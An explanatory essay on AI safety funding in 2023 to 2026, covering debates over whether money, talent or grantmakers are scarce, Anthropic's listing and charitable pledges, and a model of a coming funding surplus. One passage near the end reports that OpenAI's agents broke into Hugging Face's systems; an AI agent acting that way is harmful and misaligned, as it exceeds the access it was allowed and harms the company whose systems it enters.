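In 2023 people in the field were already arguing over whether the real shortage was money or staff. People who surveyed the funders that autumn concluded that the Long-Term Future Fund lacked money, while Open Philanthropy's AI teams lacked staff.

People disagreed partly because they meant different things by "talent". A funder that counts only people who could lead a research group will find very few and have money left over, while one that counts every promising graduate will run out of money before it runs out of people. One way to test whether money or talent is scarcer is to ask whether the field would gain more from another good researcher or from that person's salary, say $100,000. If good people are waiting for jobs, the salary is worth more because it can hire one of them immediately.

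About 460 people applied for the summer 2023 round of SERI MATS, a mentoring programme whose graduates the LTFF often funded, and about 60 got in. The programme cost less than $1 million, which funders could afford. Some people therefore thought that experienced researchers to act as mentors, and people able to set up such a programme, were scarcer than applicants or money. The acceptance rate alone cannot settle this, since it doesn't show how many of the roughly 400 rejected applicants would have done well.

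Others replied that a shortage of money can cause a shortage of talent. People become good researchers through training and paid practice, so a field that can't afford either will later have too few good researchers. In late 2024 Todd still listed MATS among the programmes that could take more fellows with more money, though he expected each extra place to be worth somewhat less. A shortage of mentors may have the same cause, since some of the people the LTFF could not afford to support in 2023 had just finished MATS and were the most likely mentors for later years.

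By 2025 Open Philanthropy was describing "a severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck" in AI safety while also asking for more donors. Berger and Oehlsen described the bottleneck in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, and the appeal for donors followed in the next essay in the series.

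## Whether the field can use the money on offer, 2026

Luke Muehlhauser complained in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), that too few people were available to place the money on offer. He reported that in May 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants that year with Good Ventures' money, compared with $46 million of recorded AI safety grants in 2023. The newer figure probably covers a wider range of work. He also reported that Coefficient was advising dozens of other donors, some with billions of dollars to give.

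### Money spent, promised and hoped for

Six months later, in November, Anthropic listed on the stock market at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examined what the company, its staff and its founders had promised to charity. At the listing price, the promises are worth nearly $250 billion, but some are much firmer than others. The employee figures below are TechCrunch's estimates, adjusted to the listing price.

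| Source | Value | State of the money in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI grants from Good Ventures | about $1 billion for the year | An annual budget, already turning into grants |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has put in the shares, but it owns the fund and has announced no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | $20 billion | Many staff cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
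| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their shares | $112 billion | Revocable, with no dates or recipients |

In 2026, AI safety groups could expect to receive only the money in the first row. Anthropic's listing documents describe the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell most of their shares. Employees can put their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on.

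The values also change quickly. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private share price to value the pledge, which was worth $112 billion a month later. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later.

Much of this money will go to other causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that global health and animal welfare charities were preparing to ask for it too. Of the gifts Anthropic had already announced, $50 million was for charities around San Francisco, $200 million was for work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million was for placing early-career workers at nonprofits. Another $40 million went to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. According to *AI safety's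 funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Alexander Berger expected wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American giving, but that projection covered every cause and assumed that OpenAI would also go public.

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's charitable arm, may have more to give than Anthropic's founders. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) values the foundation's stake in OpenAI at $221.5 billion, but any estimate of how much of that will go to AI safety is a guess.

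### The case for more grantmakers

In March 2026 Julian Hazell guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating and recommending AI safety grants day to day. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving, and wrote in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that proposals that plausibly met its bar were regularly rejected or left waiting too long because staff had no time to assess them. Muehlhauser predicted that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

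Dividing $1 billion among 30 to 60 grantmakers gives $17 million to $33 million each. Muehlhauser therefore expected a newcomer to place about as much as an average grantmaker, or more. That could happen only if many good grants were going unmade, and Coefficient Giving's recent history suggests they were. Its technical safety team roughly tripled in a year, and the team's grants rose from $40–50 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team thought the new grants did about as much good per dollar as the old ones, but it was judging its own work, and too early for most of the grants to have produced results.

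The $30 million figure still overstates what a new hire adds, because colleagues would have made some of the same grants anyway, perhaps a few months later.

Muehlhauser wanted the new staff to spend much of their time on *active grantmaking*, which means finding a gap, designing a project to fill it and recruiting a founder. He listed projects that nobody had yet proposed well enough, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and technology for checking whether parties are keeping to an agreement on AI. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, so Coefficient Giving had closed its open call for AI governance proposals to make room for it. Jake Mendel, who works on its technical grants, wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that people wrongly imagine the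 job consists of deciding borderline cases from a pile of applications.

### Doubts about the bottleneck

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has been a temporary recommender for the SFF, was not convinced. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five groups, as a quick illustration, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. Palisade, Apollo and METR test or study dangerous behaviour in AI models, MATS trains researchers, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. Alexander also pointed out that SFF recommenders allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the SFF may be doing harm.

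Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good group might still be short of money:

- It wants other funders, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- It could do some good with more money, but too little to clear the funding bar.
- It has found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff cannot reassess every group every few months.
- It is waiting for a renewal that nobody has time to investigate.

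Only the last two explanations support the claim that grantmakers are the bottleneck, because a group that wants a second funder needs another donor, and more grantmaking staff would not lift a project over the bar. Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five groups individually, so his reply does not show which explanation matters most. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the SFF which of the four applied to each applicant, to help the SFF direct its money.

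Alexander's five groups would take $50 million in total, or 5 per cent of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion AI budget for 2026. Coefficient Giving could grant that much with a few quick decisions. Granting the whole budget this way would require a hundred established groups that could each absorb $10 million more, and the field probably does not have that many. Alexander's objection therefore works well against slow renewals for known organisations, but less well against the claim that creating new ones takes staff.

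Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving did not investigate grants less thoroughly. Hazell replied in June that AI safety funders were already less thorough than a year earlier. A third commenter thought Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, which seemed a reason to be careful.

Marcus Abramovitch tried to test the claim using rough figures of 1,400 full-time workers in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker has fewer than three organisations to oversee. Many of the workers are at AI companies or in government and don't need grants, so the true load would be even lighter.

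A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with people who *could* work on AI safety if somebody paid them. The budget supports this answer, since $1 billion spread over 1,400 workers is about $700,000 each, far more than most of them cost to employ. Some of the money pays for computing or covers several years, but much of it must be meant for people and organisations not yet in the field, and the number of existing workers is a poor guide to how long it will take to find them.

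Abramovitch's second argument, which is harder to answer, was that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves instead of making grants. Muehlhauser accepted that founders were scarce too, but thought grantmakers could find more by spending more time looking, and said that much of his team's success had come from founders outside its own network. Hazell wrote that founding and building up very ambitious organisations was probably even more neglected than grantmaking. If Hazell is right, Coefficient Giving could slow the field down by hiring a capable founder as a grantmaker.

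Alexander no longer urged friends to apply for such jobs, because organisations that pleaded for more people then turned away thousands. Muehlhauser, by contrast, had extended his deadline because too few people applied. He said that generalist posts often suited people straight out of university, but his team could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. The shortage was therefore partly of people who could train new grantmakers, and hiring more beginners would at first make it worse.

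### A model of the coming surplus

Chuzeville tried to estimate how much of the new wealth AI safety could use. He starts with two fortunes, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the $78 billion he attributes to Anthropic's founders. He then estimates how much of each can be turned into cash, how much the owners will give away each year, and how much of that will go to AI safety in a strict sense. In the central case, the money on offer rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when both fortunes become available, and then stays roughly level until 2035. The yearly sum is about 2.3 per cent of the two fortunes combined.

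In 2028 the field can use only $0.92 billion of the money on offer. By 2035 it could use $14.86 billion a year, which implies average growth of about 49 per cent a year. The table below applies that rate to every year, first from Chuzeville's starting point and then from one twice as high. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | On offer | Usable | Left over | Usable, starting twice as high | Left over |
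|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6.84 | 0.92 | 5.92 | 1.84 | 5.00 |
| 2029 | 6.84 | 1.37 | 5.47 | 2.74 | 4.10 |
| 2030 | 6.84 | 2.04 | 4.80 | 4.07 | 2.77 |
| 2031 | 6.84 | 3.03 | 3.81 | 6.06 | 0.78 |
| 2032 | 6.84 | 4.51 | 2.33 | 9.02 | none |
| Total left over | | | about 22 | | about 13 |

Chuzeville's backlog for these years is about $20 billion, so assuming even growth gives a result close to his. In his model, the field catches up in 2033 with the amount of money offered each year.

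Chuzeville's starting point looks low. Coefficient Giving alone expected to spend more on AI in 2026 than the whole field can use in 2028 under his model. The figures differ in scope, because his $0.22 billion for 2025 covers only strict AI safety funding, while Coefficient Giving's budget covers AI grants of every kind and may include money for later years. But even if only half of the $1 billion budget fits the strict definition and gets used within the year, annual growth of 49 per cent would bring that half to $1.1 billion by 2028, before counting any other funder. A higher starting point would shrink the backlog considerably without removing it. The budget also shows only how much Coefficient Giving can hand out, and it will take years to learn how well grantees use the money.

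The growth rate matters just as much. Chuzeville's rate is close to Berger's 2024 estimate for the growth in good opportunities, but the field would have to sustain it for seven years. If the field grew by 30 per cent a year from $0.92 billion, it would not catch up until 2036. The sum on offer could also be larger. Anthropic's listing raised the value of the founders' pledge to about 40 per cent above its October level, and the same increase in the founders' part of the model would add about $1.5 billion a year.

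Chuzeville called the model a scenario rather than a forecast. A backlog also need not be wasted, since donors can invest the money and give it later. But Muehlhauser wrote that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected AI to take over AI research entirely within a year or two. If they are right, money that the field can use only in 2033 may come too late to help.

### Shortages that remained

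Some kinds of work were still short of money in 2026. People who raise funds for political advocacy said research charities had plenty while lobbying groups struggled. This is partly because American law restricts foundations' support for lobbying and election campaigns, so this work depends on individuals and companies. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action was large by the field's standards, but it came from a company that AI laws would regulate. Critics of Anthropic also feared that its newly rich shareholders would favour technical research over campaigns to slow or stop AI development.

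Untested projects by unknown people also had trouble because few funders had time to look at them. The research organisation FAR.AI had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give away, but "limited evaluation capacity" restricted it to researchers nominated by established experts, according to its *Grantmaking* page. The LTFF and Coefficient Giving's open call for governance work have closed. Some newer funders took open applications. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million, with Macroscopic Ventures, for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the first application was supposed to take less than an hour.

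Coefficient Giving focused on finding founders. It advertised for recruiters dedicated to headhunting them, and *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* offered $5,000 for referring a successful candidate. In 2026 it also launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

Such efforts can take years to produce results. Hazell cites MATS, which received its first $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. Its first group had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. It is one of the field's most successful projects, so most new ones will probably grow more slowly, and some may not survive.

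### What a fall in AI shares would do

Most of the money expected after 2026 depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted reported an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn also had much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a group that had found second and third funders could still lose all of them at once in a crash.

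An 80 per cent fall would cut the founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion, still more than 20 times Coefficient Giving's AI budget for 2026. The greater danger is to groups that hire staff or sign leases because they expect a gift that has not arrived, as some Future Fund grantees did in 2022. Shares a charity already holds would lose value in a crash, but the charity would still own them, so early gifts offer some protection that pledges don't.

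Stan also saw a problem with funding outside scrutiny of AI companies from wealth that depends on how well those companies do. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which hoped the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic would bring much larger sums.

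One person Chen consulted thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled. But AI companies could also lose their value while AI development continued. Chen gave the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's model, in which case many of the people who had meant to fund safety work could lose their fortunes.
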